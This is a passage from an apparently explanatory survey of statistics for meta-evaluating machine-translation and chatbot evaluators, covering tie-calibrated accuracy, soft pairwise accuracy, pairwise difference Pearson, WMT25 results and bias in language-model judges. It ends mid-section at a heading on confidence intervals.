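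A more serious objection is that tie calibration fits the threshold on the test data. Deutsch and colleagues tried choosing it on the previous year's data instead. With the neural evaluator BLEURT-20, this worked for English–German, where accuracy changed by about 2% (relative). It failed for Chinese–English, probably because humans tied 23% of the pairs in one year and 41% in the next. They concluded that thresholds don't carry over between dissimilar datasets, but argued that the comparison is still fair because every evaluator gets its best threshold on the same test set.

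Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, dispute this. A threshold can give an evaluator with continuous scores almost any proportion of ties, but it cannot remove the ties already present in whole-number scores. To measure the effect, they added random noise to the scores of GEMBA-MQM (a version of GEMBA that marks errors) and MaTESe. The noise was too small to reverse any real difference, so it only put equal scores in a random order. A fair test should not rank the noisy copies above the originals.

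They then removed tied or untied pairs from the Chinese–English data of WMT23 to vary the proportion of human ties. When ties were relatively rare, the noisy copies clearly beat the originals. With no human ties, the noisy copy of GEMBA-MQM would have ranked second among the evaluators they plotted, and the original second to last. As ties became more common, the gap closed. The case without ties is artificial, since humans tied between 15% and 53% of pairs in the WMT data that Perrella and colleagues examined. But only 24% of pairs were tied in the unmodified Chinese–English set, which is low enough for the bias to matter.

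Fitting the threshold on separate data doesn't solve the problem. Perrella and colleagues set aside a fifth of the data for calibration and found that the ranking changed when they varied the proportion of ties in it. Evaluators with continuous scores fell in the ranking whenever the calibration proportion was far from that in the test data. So fitting the threshold on the test data does favour these evaluators, but fitting it on separate data can disadvantage them just as arbitrarily.

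### Soft pairwise accuracy

Tie calibration doesn't help with whole systems, because their average human scores are almost never exactly equal. The certainty of a difference matters more there, but it is not reflected in pairwise accuracy. Kocmi and colleagues had already found that an evaluator's own certainty is informative. When they discarded the pairs for which a significance test on COMET's scores found no clear difference, COMET's accuracy rose from 83.4% to 95.1%.

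Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which Thompson and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps it. For each pair of systems $i$ and $j$, it uses a p-value from the human scores, $p_{ij}^h$, and one from the evaluator's scores, $p_{ij}^e$:

$$\text{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \left|p_{ij}^h - p_{ij}^e\right|\right)$$

This is the average, over all pairs of systems, of one minus the distance between the two p-values.

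The p-values come from a paired permutation test, which randomly swaps or keeps the two systems' scores on each input and then computes the difference between their averages. Thompson and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference is at least as large as the real one. Because the test is one-sided, the p-value also shows the direction of the difference. If system $i$ is clearly better than system $j$, random swaps almost never produce such a large lead, so the p-value is close to 0. It is close to 1 if $i$ is clearly worse, and near 0.5 if the two are about equal.

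Rounding both p-values to 0 or 1 turns SPA back into pairwise accuracy. Some invented pairs show what the rounding costs:

| Human p-value | Evaluator p-value | Credit under pairwise accuracy | Credit under SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the first row, neither the humans nor the evaluator can separate the systems, and SPA treats this as near-perfect agreement. In the fourth row, the evaluator picks the same winner as the humans but loses credit because its result is far more certain than theirs. Thompson and colleagues illustrate the calculation with Prism, a neural evaluator, on the English–German data of WMT23. On one pair of systems, the human p-value was 0.53 and Prism's was 0.11, so SPA gives a credit of 0.58, while pairwise accuracy gives 0. On another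 pair, Prism preferred the wrong system with high confidence, and SPA gives a credit of 0.04.

No true ranking of evaluators is known to check SPA against, so Thompson and colleagues tested how stable and discriminating it is. They used six sets of MQM scores from WMT22 and WMT23, each with 12 to 15 systems and 20 to 25 reference-based evaluators. In the first experiment, they removed systems at random, recomputed the evaluators' results and compared them with those from all systems. SPA changed less than pairwise accuracy on all six sets. In the second, they varied the number of segments and computed 95% confidence intervals for two strong evaluators, MetricX-23 and XCOMET. The intervals were narrower with SPA and reached their final width with fewer segments.

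SPA also distinguishes more evaluators than pairwise accuracy does. On the English–German data of WMT22, pairwise accuracy gave the 21 evaluators only 11 different values, with five evaluators sharing one value, while SPA gave each evaluator its own. The extra distinctions could be spurious precision, so Thompson and colleagues tested which differences between evaluators were statistically significant. Of the 210 pairs of evaluators, 108 differed significantly with pairwise accuracy and 163 with SPA. Over the six sets, SPA produced on average 31% more significant comparisons and 40% more groups of evaluators with distinct ranks. The two statistics gave most evaluators similar values, which fits the explanation that rounding the p-values mainly adds noise.

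WMT adopted SPA for 2024 and 2025. The experiments are a good reason to prefer it to pairwise accuracy, but they don't show that it is the best statistic. Gao and colleagues, who propose to rank evaluators by how much human annotation they save, counted significant comparisons on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, and Pearson's $r$ separated more pairs of evaluators than SPA on all six. On the English–German data of WMT22, it separated 355 of 465 pairs, against 306 for SPA. By this count alone, WMT should have gone back to Pearson's $r$, but $r$ is sensitive to extreme systems.

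Gao and colleagues also object that p-values are neither effect sizes nor calibrated probabilities, so they regard SPA as a heuristic. A p-value depends on the size of a difference, how much the scores vary, and the number of segments. Suppose the average human difference between two systems is 0.05 times the standard deviation of the segment-by-segment differences, and the evaluator's average difference is 0.1 times its own standard deviation. With 100 segments, the p-values are about 0.31 and 0.16, and SPA gives the pair a credit of 0.85. With the same systems and evaluator but 1,600 segments, the p-values are about 0.02 and 0.00, and the credit is 0.98.

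With enough segments, every real difference, however small, gives a p-value near 0 or 1. SPA then becomes pairwise accuracy and counts a trivial difference as heavily as a large one, so it handles small differences well only while the sample is small enough to leave them uncertain. But Thompson and colleagues point out that because p-values level off near 0 and 1, one terrible system can't dominate the result as it can with Pearson's $r$.

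### Pairwise difference Pearson

Tie-calibrated accuracy has its own trouble with small differences. Once two translations are no longer tied, one minor error counts as much as a complete mistranslation. DiIanni and Deutsch propose a segment-level statistic, pairwise difference Pearson (PDP), that takes the size of the difference into account. For each input, it takes the difference between the scores of every two systems, and then computes one Pearson correlation over the differences from all inputs together:

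$$\text{PDP} = \text{Corr}\left(\{(x_i^j - x_k^j,\; z_i^j - z_k^j)\}_{i,k=1,\,j=1}^{N,\,M}\right)$$

Each pair goes in twice, once in each direction, so the order of the systems makes no difference. DiIanni and Deutsch prove that, within one set of scores, replacing the scores with all their pairwise differences doubles the covariance and both variances, and so leaves Pearson's $r$ unchanged. It follows that, for a matrix without empty cells, PDP is also

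$$\text{PDP} = \frac{\sum_{j}\sum_{i} (x_i^j - \bar{x}^j)(z_i^j - \bar{z}^j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{j}\sum_{i} (x_i^j - \bar{x}^j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{j}\sum_{i} (z_i^j - \bar{z}^j)^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}^j$ and $\bar{z}^j$ are the average scores for input $j$. In other words, PDP is the pooled correlation after subtracting each input's average from its scores. An evaluator gains nothing by recognising hard inputs, because that only affects the averages. And since there is only one division at the end, inputs on which the translations differ a lot count for more than inputs on which they barely differ. When Pearson's $r$ is computed for each input separately, a single trivial error among otherwise perfect translations becomes an extreme value and can decide that input's correlation.

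PDP can be positive for an evaluator that puts most pairs in the wrong order. In the earlier worked example, evaluator X got only 3 of 12 pairs right and its average correlation by input was −0.53, but its PDP is 0.26 because the differences on the one input it judged correctly are much larger than those on the other three. Evaluator Y got all 12 pairs right, but its PDP is only 0.75 because it exaggerated the differences on one input.

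DiIanni and Deutsch tested PDP partly with sentinel evaluators, which Perrella and colleagues had introduced to expose flaws in agreement statistics. One of them sees only the translation, without the source text or a reference. It can notice clumsy language but can't tell whether the meaning is right, so a good statistic should rank it low. Its ranks among the 26 evaluators of WMT24 were:

| Language pair | Pearson, pooled | Pearson, by input | Tie-calibrated accuracy | PDP |
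|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 10 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 19 | 22 | 12 | 21 |
| English–Spanish | 8 | 11 | 10 | 7 |

PDP ranks this sentinel much lower than tie-calibrated accuracy does on two of the three language pairs, but higher on English–Spanish. DiIanni and Deutsch consider the English–Spanish result less reliable because so many translations had perfect scores. But Pearson's $r$ by input does about as well as PDP on Japanese–Chinese and better on English–Spanish, so the sentinel is stronger evidence against tie-calibrated accuracy than for PDP in particular.

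A second experiment shows why PDP and tie-calibrated accuracy differ. Using the English–German MQM annotations of WMT24, DiIanni and Deutsch built 23 artificial evaluators, each of which perfectly reports the errors of one category and ignores all others. Annotators marked 1,884 punctuation errors, with an average penalty of only 0.14 points. The punctuation evaluator came third under tie-calibrated accuracy and 15th under PDP. Annotators found 39 translations so bad that they gave them the full 25-point penalty. The evaluator that detected only these came 16th under tie-calibrated accuracy and second under PDP.

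Here PDP is closer to the annotators' priorities, since the 39 hopeless translations account for 975 penalty points and all the punctuation errors for only 262. Over all 23 categories, though, the two statistics correlate about equally well with the total penalty (Spearman 0.90 for tie-calibrated accuracy and 0.88 for PDP). Tie-calibrated accuracy correlates more strongly than PDP with how often an error occurs (0.66 against 0.40), while PDP correlates more strongly with how severe it is on average (0.74 against 0.30).

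PDP inherits Pearson's sensitivity to extreme values. DiIanni and Deutsch treated the human scores as a perfect evaluator, added various kinds of noise, and measured how far each statistic fell. PDP and the pooled correlation fell least under random noise in every score and under a bias towards one system. A bias that shifted all translations of the same source together affected only the pooled correlation. But a single extreme score lowered PDP and the pooled correlation more than it lowered Pearson's $r$ by input or tie-calibrated accuracy. DiIanni and Deutsch think this is the lesser problem, because people can find extreme scores by inspecting the data and cap them, whereas random noise is always present. That seems reasonable for faulty scores, but it is less clear what to do when an extreme score is correct, because capping it removes information about severity that PDP was designed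 to keep.

The table sets these statistics side by side, with the years in which WMT used them officially.

| Statistic | Official use at WMT | Rewards | Ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's $\rho$ | Systems, 2007–2013 | The right rank for each system | How far apart the systems are |
| Pearson's $r$ | Systems, 2014–2020 | Differences in proportion to the human ones | Most errors among close systems if one system is extreme |
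| Kendall's $\tau$ (four versions) | Segments, 2010–2022 | The right order where humans see a difference | Correctly predicted ties; size of differences |
| Pairwise accuracy | Systems, 2021–2023 | The right winner in each pair | Size and certainty of the difference |
| Tie-calibrated accuracy | Segments, 2023–2025 | The right winner, or a tie where humans tie | Size of differences beyond the threshold |
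| SPA | Systems, 2024–2025 | The same winner with the same certainty | Size of a difference once it is certain |
| PDP | None up to 2025 | Differences within an input in proportion to the human ones | Differences between inputs; most errors on close pairs |

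## Why can an evaluator rank systems well and single outputs badly?

An evaluator can misjudge a large share of single outputs and still rank systems well, because averaging over hundreds of outputs mostly cancels random errors. It doesn't cancel an error that the evaluator repeats on every output of the same system. How well an evaluator ranks systems therefore depends heavily on whether its errors favour particular systems, and only partly on how many it makes.

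Researchers noticed the gap between system-level and segment-level agreement long before they used language models as evaluators. Wei notes that in WMT's tests of translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human judgments was above 0.9 for whole systems and below 0.5 for single segments. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) reports a similar gap for text generation more broadly. The evaluators it tested were reasonable guides to the quality of a system but unreliable on single sentences.

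### Noise and bias

A simple model splits the evaluator's score for system $i$ on segment $j$ into three parts:

$$x_i^j = q_i + b_i + e_i^j$$

Here $q_i$ is the true quality of the system, $b_i$ is a fixed bias (the amount by which the evaluator overrates or underrates everything this system writes), and $e_i^j$ is noise that differs from output to output. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the human scores are exact and that the quality gap between any two systems is the same on every segment. The average over $M$ segments is then

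$$\bar{x}_i = q_i + b_i + \bar{e}_i$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$, the noise left in the average has a standard deviation of only $\sigma_e/\sqrt{M}$. The bias is the same in every term, so averaging leaves it as it was. If quality, bias and noise are unrelated to each other and there are many systems, Pearson's correlation with the human scores is

$$r_{\text{seg}} = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}}, \qquad r_{\text{sys}} = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2/M}}$$

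where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations of quality and bias across systems. Take a quality spread of 5 points, noise of 30 points per output and 400 segments, so that the noise in each average is $30/\sqrt{400} = 1.5$ points. The table gives the correlations for three invented evaluators.

| Evaluator | Bias spread | Noise per output | Single outputs | Systems, 400 segments | Systems, unlimited segments |
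|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, no bias | 0 | 30 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Noisy, biased | 5 | 30 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Less noisy, biased | 5 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Adding the bias barely changes the correlation on single outputs, because 5 points of bias are small next to 30 points of noise. At the system level the noise is only 1.5 points, and the same bias lowers the correlation from 0.96 to 0.69. A segment-level test can therefore miss a bias that distorts the ranking of systems. Of the first and last evaluators, the less noisy one has nearly twice the correlation on single outputs but a clearly lower correlation on systems.

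Suppose system A is 5 points better than system B and the evaluator's noise is again 30 points per output. Without bias, the evaluator scores A's output higher on only about 55% of segments, but over 400 segments it gives A the higher average 99% of the time. Now suppose the evaluator overrates B by 8 points. Its accuracy on single segments falls only from 55% to 47%, but the chance that A gets the higher average falls to 8%. With 1,600 segments, that chance is 0.2%, so collecting more outputs makes the wrong ranking more likely.

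Only differences in bias between systems matter here. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, describe a language-model judge that scores answers 0.3 points lower than humans do. In their example, its Pearson correlation with the human scores is 0.95, but its Cohen's kappa is only 0.45. Kappa measures how often two raters give the same label, corrected for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

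where $P_o$ is the observed share of identical labels and $P_e$ is the share expected if the two raters labelled independently. A judge that is equally harsh on every system has a low kappa but ranks the systems as before. Harshness towards some systems and leniency towards others would change the ranking.

Real data depart from the model in several ways. A system's quality varies from segment to segment, and an evaluator that follows this variation has a higher segment-level correlation than the model predicts. Human scores contain noise too, which costs far more at the segment level. If each human score in the example had 20 points of noise, the unbiased evaluator's correlation would fall from 0.16 to 0.04 on single outputs but only from 0.96 to 0.94 on systems. The evaluator is thus not responsible for all of a low segment-level figure. (Noise and bias are also not the only way for the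 levels to diverge: in the earlier example of evaluators X and Y, a single input with widely spread scores decided the averages.)

### How much of the error is bias?

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, estimated the bias and variance of real evaluators. They defined a system's true quality as the average of infinitely many human judgments. Human scores therefore have no bias by definition, but they have a lot of variance, because a different sample of sentences and annotators would give a different average. Automatic evaluators have little variance but some bias.

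Their data were 1,324 pairs of translation systems from WMT's 2016 to 2019 contests and 136 pairs of summarization systems. For each pair, they randomly resampled the outputs and human judgments thousands of times and recorded how often the evaluator and the humans picked different winners. They split this error rate into three parts. Bias is the share of pairs on which the evaluator would pick the wrong winner even with an unlimited test set. Variance is the effect of the limited test set on the evaluator's choice. The third part comes from noise in the human scores.

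| Evaluator | Texts | Pairs with different winners | From bias | From variance | From human noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Translations | 10.2% | 8.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| chrF | Translations | 12.4% | 10.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| BLEU | Translations | 14.1% | 12.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| ROUGE | Summaries | 29.6% | 29.4% | 0.8% | −0.6% |

ROUGE counts word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE's last figure is negative because random errors in the human scores sometimes match an evaluator's wrong choice. Bias accounts for 84% of BERTScore's errors, 90% of BLEU's and nearly all of ROUGE's, so running these evaluators on more text would hardly improve their rankings of systems.

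Even so, a biased evaluator can be more accurate than a small human evaluation. On the translation data, BERTScore picked the right winner about as often as humans did with 600 judgments per system. In the model, the number of human judgments needed to match an evaluator depends on the evaluator's bias. If human judgments of a system's outputs vary by 30 points, the average of $n$ judgments is off by about $30/\sqrt{n}$ points. An evaluator with a bias spread of 5 and 1.5 points of remaining noise is off by about 5.2 points, which equals the error of 33 human judgments. With a bias spread of 1 and the same noise, it is off by about 1.8 points, and matching it takes 277 judgments.

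Wei and Jia use this to explain a result from WMT 2020, where the human evaluation of one pair of systems disagreed with most of the automatic evaluators. When annotators scored the pair again, the new result matched the evaluators. The first human evaluation could have been unbiased and still wrong by chance.

They also calculated that human evaluation quickly becomes impractical for similar systems. Detecting a difference of one point on a 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 judgments, even if annotators always gave each translation its true score. The five best Chinese–English systems at WMT in 2019 were less than three points apart. BERTScore showed a significant difference in more than half of the pairs for which the human scores showed none.

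This last result is less of an advantage than it seems. A significance test on BERTScore's averages rules out noise as the cause of a difference, but the difference may still come from bias rather than quality. Bias is most likely to exceed the true gap when the gap is small. Wei and Jia recognise that evaluators are biased, and recommend using them for close comparisons partly because there may be no other option. The figure of 600 judgments is an average over all pairs, so it is a poor guide to any particular close pair. It also depends on treating WMT's mix of crowdworkers and researchers as unbiased. Freitag and colleagues' study of MQM instead treated professional translators as the standard, and found that some automatic evaluators agreed with them better than the crowdworkers did.

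### The contrast at WMT25

At WMT25, the evaluators that ranked highest at the system level often ranked much lower at the segment level. The table gives their results for the 14 language pairs with reference translations. Evaluators share a rank if the organisers' significance tests didn't separate them.

| Evaluator | Type | Systems: SPA | Rank | Segments: tie-calibrated accuracy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
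| GPT-4.1 | Prompted language model | 0.849 | 1 | 0.489 | 18 |
| TASER-Ref | OpenAI's o3 with a procedure for assessing translations | 0.846 | 1 | 0.549 | 5 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted language model | 0.833 | 2 | 0.352 | 31 |
| Command A | Prompted language model | 0.812 | 3 | 0.382 | 29 |
| YiSi-1 | Compares word meanings with the reference | 0.791 | 4 | 0.558 | 1 |
| chrF | Compares characters with the reference | 0.789 | 4 | 0.554 | 2 |
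| Llama 4 Maverick | Prompted language model | 0.730 | 7 | 0.176 | 38 |

The two levels use different statistics, so only the ranks are comparable between them. GPT-4.1 ranked first on systems but 18th on segments, and Claude 4 ranked second on systems but 31st on segments. YiSi-1, an evaluator from 2019, ranked fourth on systems and first on segments. The choice of SPA doesn't explain these differences, since GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 and still ranked first when Lavie and colleagues used ordinary pairwise accuracy.

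Under this model, the prompted language models may have a lot of noise on each output but little bias towards particular systems, while YiSi-1 may have less noise and more bias. The published results don't confirm this, because they don't break down each evaluator's errors by system.

Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and offer only tentative explanations. The organisers had deliberately chosen source texts that are hard to translate. The segments were longer and fewer than in earlier years, and the contest covered a wider variety of languages, with a correspondingly wider range of translation quality. These changes could explain why the segment-level ranking differed from earlier years, when trained neural evaluators had done better. It is less clear why they would hurt a prompted language model on segments and not on systems. Lavie and colleagues did not test the explanations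 separately, and they ask for further analysis.

The statistic itself may be part of the cause. One of the sentinel evaluators at WMT25 sees only the source text, so it gives all translations of a source the same score. Its tie-calibrated accuracy is therefore the share of pairs that humans tied, which averaged 0.193. Perrella and colleagues had found that tie-calibrated accuracy puts evaluators with coarse scores at a disadvantage when human ties are rare, and 19% is fairly low. Language models asked for a score out of 100 tend to return round numbers, so some of them probably lost accuracy to ties that no threshold can remove.

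The available competitors matter as well. On the two language pairs without references, where YiSi-1 and chrF could not take part, GPT-4.1 ranked second on systems and fourth on segments. Claude 4 ranked second and 16th. And TASER-Ref, which is built on a language model, did well at both levels on the main 14 pairs, so a low segment-level rank is not inevitable for this type of evaluator. (The combined WMT25 ranking, which averages the two levels, hides most of this.)

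### Judges of chatbots

Chatbot developers face the same question, because they usually use language-model judges to compare whole systems. Their standard for human preference is Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes produces a ranking. In this model, each system has a strength $s_i$, and system $i$ beats system $k$ with probability $s_i/(s_i+s_k)$.

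In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) had 48 judges score 63 systems' answers to 500 requests each, producing about 1.5 million scores. Eight judges were reward models, networks trained to score answers so that developers can use the scores to train other models. The other 40 came from prompting ten language models in four ways: to give a number from 0 to 100, to choose one of five verbal grades, to answer whether the response is good (with the probability of "yes" as the score), or to compare the response with one from GPT-4.

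The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B with verbal grades, had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.83 with the Arena ranking, so it ordered about 91% of the pairs of systems the same way the Arena did. A reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.82, slightly above the 0.81 of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. How the language model was prompted mattered nearly as much as which model was used, and asking for a number or a grade usually worked better than asking for a comparison.

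Gera and colleagues argue that how a judge's errors are distributed across systems can matter more than how many it makes. In an extreme case, a judge that overrated every answer from one of the 63 systems and made no other mistakes would judge about 98% of the answers correctly but still misplace that system. When they compared their results with RewardBench, which tests judges on single pairs of answers, the judges that scored higher on RewardBench did not always rank systems better. They note that the comparison is imperfect because the prompts differed slightly and some newer reward models may be overfitted to RewardBench.

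Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide cleaner evidence on this point in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. They ranked twelve language models as judges on the Alpaca Farm dataset, first by the share of single comparisons that matched the human choice, then by how well the resulting system ranking matched the human one. The two rankings of the judges differed substantially, even though the requests, systems and human judgments were identical. The system-level ranking of judges from Alpaca Farm was much closer to the system-level ranking from Chatbot Arena, even though the requests and systems there were different.

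The main experiment covered 18 systems and two sets of requests, Alpaca Eval and the harder Arena Hard. With paired comparisons, GPT-4o's ranking had a Spearman correlation with the Arena ranking of 0.94 on Arena Hard and 0.88 on Alpaca Eval. The smallest judges did badly, and Llama 2 7B had a negative correlation (−0.13) on Alpaca Eval.

For some judges, the correlation also depended heavily on how scores for single answers were combined into a system score. When Llama 3.1 70B scored each answer separately on Alpaca Eval, averaging its scores gave a correlation of 0.56. Converting the same scores into wins and losses on each request and fitting a Bradley–Terry model gave 0.88. Gao, Liu and colleagues explain that the smaller judges give most answers very similar scores, and that comparing scores within a request preserves the slight differences. The conversion doesn't always help, though.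 For Mixtral 8x7B on Arena Hard, it gave only 0.27, while plain averaging gave 0.67.

High correlations over all 18 systems also hide weak results on similar ones, because a set that ranges from very weak to very strong makes any judge look reliable. Gao, Liu and colleagues recomputed Kendall's $\tau$ using only pairs of systems with close Arena ratings, after removing pairs whose 95% confidence intervals overlapped so that the human order was reasonably certain. $\tau$ fell sharply for nearly all the judges. For GPT-4o on Alpaca Eval, it was 0.25 lower for systems within about 40 rating points of each other. (Users prefer a system with a 40-point lead about 56% of the time.) The noise-and-bias model predicts this decline. With a bias spread of 5 and 400 segments, an evaluator gets the order of two systems wrong about 25% of the time if their true gap is 5 points, but only 0.3% of the time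 if it is 20 points.

### Do the errors cancel?

When language-model judges are reported to agree poorly with humans on single answers, their defenders often reply that the errors cancel out once enough answers are averaged. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes covering nine systems and 33 pairs of systems, and had five judges compare the same pairs of answers, each in both orders. If a judge picked different systems in the two orders, Han and Kim counted the result as a tie. Because every comparison had a human vote, they could measure agreement at both levels on the same data.

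They had registered in advance the hypothesis that kappa on single comparisons would be low (a median below 0.6) but Kendall's $\tau$ between the judges' rankings and the human ranking would be high (a median above 0.8). The median kappa was indeed low, at 0.22, but the median $\tau$ was only 0.67, with values ranging from 0.17 to 0.89.

The table shows the results for each judge. The three provider columns give the judge's score for a provider's systems minus the human voters' score, in percentage points, with a win counted as 100 and a tie as 50.

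| Judge | Kappa | Kendall's $\tau$ | Anthropic systems | Google systems | OpenAI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |

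The kappas are low partly because Han and Kim removed tie votes from the data, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement, and the judges called 12% to 22% of comparisons ties. A single user's vote is also noisy. Neither problem explains why the rankings differ so much between judges.

More comparisons from the same judge did not always identify the system humans preferred, either. For the 23 pairs of systems with a human win rate at least ten points away from 50%, Han and Kim drew random samples of 25, 50 and 100 comparisons. They checked whether a judge picked the humans' overall winner in at least 95% of the samples. Haiku and Flash-Lite met this threshold with 25 comparisons on 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more on 8 pairs. This is the statistical advantage that Wei and Jia described. But Sonnet failed at every sample size on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on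 16. On those pairs, the win rate from the judge's own votes was on the wrong side of 50% or too close to it.

The provider columns suggest why some judges did so much better than others. The voters had put the three Anthropic systems in the last three places, but Luna rated them far higher, which overturned much of the human ranking. Haiku and Flash-Lite also deviated from the voters by 10 points or more, but they overrated Google and OpenAI, whose systems held the top four places, and underrated Anthropic. These deviations widened existing gaps in the human ranking, so they did not lower $\tau$. The same biases might lower it on another set of systems that included a strong one from Anthropic.

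The deviations of Haiku and Flash-Lite may reflect decisiveness rather than favouritism. Gera and colleagues describe some judges as decisive, meaning they consistently exaggerate the gap between strong and weak systems. An unbiased judge would do this if its verdicts were less noisy than the average voter's, because the better system wins more single comparisons when there is less noise. The provider averages can't show which explanation is right. Decisiveness doesn't explain Luna's results, or why Opus and Sonnet ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth of nine when voters ranked it seventh.

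With only nine systems, $\tau$ alone is weak evidence, since the difference between 0.89 and 0.67 amounts to four of 36 pairs. Han and Kim also simulated judges that tied and agreed as often as the real ones but whose disagreements were placed at random, and each real judge's $\tau$ fell within the simulated range. The case for systematic bias therefore depends on the provider figures. The study is also limited because Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may have caused its poor results. In addition, the votes measure what Arena users liked, so a judge that deviates from them isn't necessarily wrong about quality.

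In this study, judges with higher segment-level agreement (kappa) had equal or higher system-level agreement ($\tau$). This differs from what Gao, Liu and colleagues found on Alpaca Farm. Five judges are too few to settle which pattern is more common, but segment-level agreement is clearly of some use as a guide to system-level agreement.

When an evaluator's scores are averaged over many outputs, random errors tend to cancel out, but errors that favour particular systems remain. A low kappa doesn't indicate which kind of error a judge makes.

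### Biases without favouritism

Some biases plainly favor a particular system. When *Decentralized Arena* (2025) used Llama 3 70B as the only judge, that model ranked first or second, next to its fine-tuned version. Developers can also tune a system to score well with an evaluator. But an evaluator can misrank systems without favoring any of them.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, analyse the simplest case, in which the judge labels each answer correct or incorrect. Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct answers, $q_1$ the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, and $q_0$ the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. The share of answers that the judge accepts is, on average,

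$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers ($q_1 = 0.9$) and rejects 70% of wrong ones ($q_0 = 0.7$). A system that is right 60% of the time then scores 66%, and one that is right 55% of the time scores 63%. Both scores are too high, however many answers the judge reads, but the order is right. If the second system's wrong answers are more persuasive, so that the judge rejects only 60% of them, its score rises to 67.5% and it overtakes the better system. This bias comes from the kind of mistakes the second system makes, since the judge applies the same standard to both.

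In this case, equal error rates across systems are enough to preserve the ranking, as long as the judge does better than chance. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that this guarantee fails with three or more grades. Suppose answers deserve 0, 1 or 2 points, but the judge gives them 0, 1.6 and 2 on average because it overrates mediocre work. A system with only mediocre answers has a true average of 1 but gets 1.6. A system with 45% worthless and 55% excellent answers has a true average of 1.1 and gets 1.1, so the judge ranks the worse system higher. Any evaluator that exaggerates some differences in quality and shrinks others can do this. BLEU may be an example, since Wei found on Chinese–English data that it picked out good translations fairly well but gave bad and average ones similar scores.

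Combining several judges helps only to the extent that their biases differ, because an average keeps any bias they share. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, found that changing the judge often reordered the models and that judges' rankings typically had a Spearman correlation of at most 0.35 with those of human panels. It recommends combining judges from different companies and regularly checking them against human scores. But in Han and Kim's data, the majority vote of all five judges had a $\tau$ of 0.78, below the 0.89 of the two best judges. Haiku and Flash-Lite come from different companies, yet they picked the same winner in all 23 pairs of systems with a clear human winner, including the one pair that both got wrong.

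### Which level to consult

System-level agreement is the relevant measure for choosing between systems, but it applies only to systems like those in the test. A correlation over a wide range of systems is poor evidence for a choice between two good ones, so it also helps to know the evaluator's accuracy on close pairs. The average difference between evaluator and human scores for each system shows which systems the evaluator favours.

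Two versions of one model probably share a style and make similar mistakes, so much of the evaluator's bias may be the same for both and cancel out when they are compared. But the quality gap between them tends to be small, so even a small difference in bias can reverse their ranking. This is a particular concern when a change affects style, such as training a chatbot to write longer answers.

Segment-level agreement is the right measure to consult when a decision depends on the scores of single outputs. Wei mentions one such use, training a system with the evaluator as its objective, as a reason to want high segment-level correlations. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) adds error analysis, since a developer looking for where a system fails has to trust the scores of individual sentences. Claude 4's second place on systems at WMT25 is therefore no reason to choose it for picking the best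 of ten translations. YiSi-1 ranked first on segments, but it cannot do this in practice because it needs a reference translation, which a new text does not have. GEMBA-v2, a language-model evaluator that works without references, is a more realistic candidate. It ranked ninth on segments and third on systems.

Neither level helps with an absolute claim, such as that a chatbot answers 80% of questions correctly. Lee and colleagues propose to have people label a small sample of answers, estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from it, and solve the equation above for $\theta$:

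$$\theta = \frac{p - (1 - q_0)}{q_1 - (1 - q_0)}$$

In their example, with $q_0 = 0.7$, $q_1 = 0.9$ and an acceptance rate of 30%, a 95% confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 labelled answers. If the judge's error rates differ between systems, each system needs its own labelled sample, and separating two systems that are five points apart would require many more than 200 labels per system.

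## How can one tell whether one evaluator really agrees better than another?

At the system level in WMT25, Lavie and colleagues ranked GPT-4.1 (0.849) and TASER-Ref (0.846) joint first, ahead of Claude 4 (0.833). Different systems and source texts would have given different figures, and perhaps a different order. A significance test estimates how likely a gap of a given size is to arise by chance alone.

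### Why separate confidence intervals are not enough

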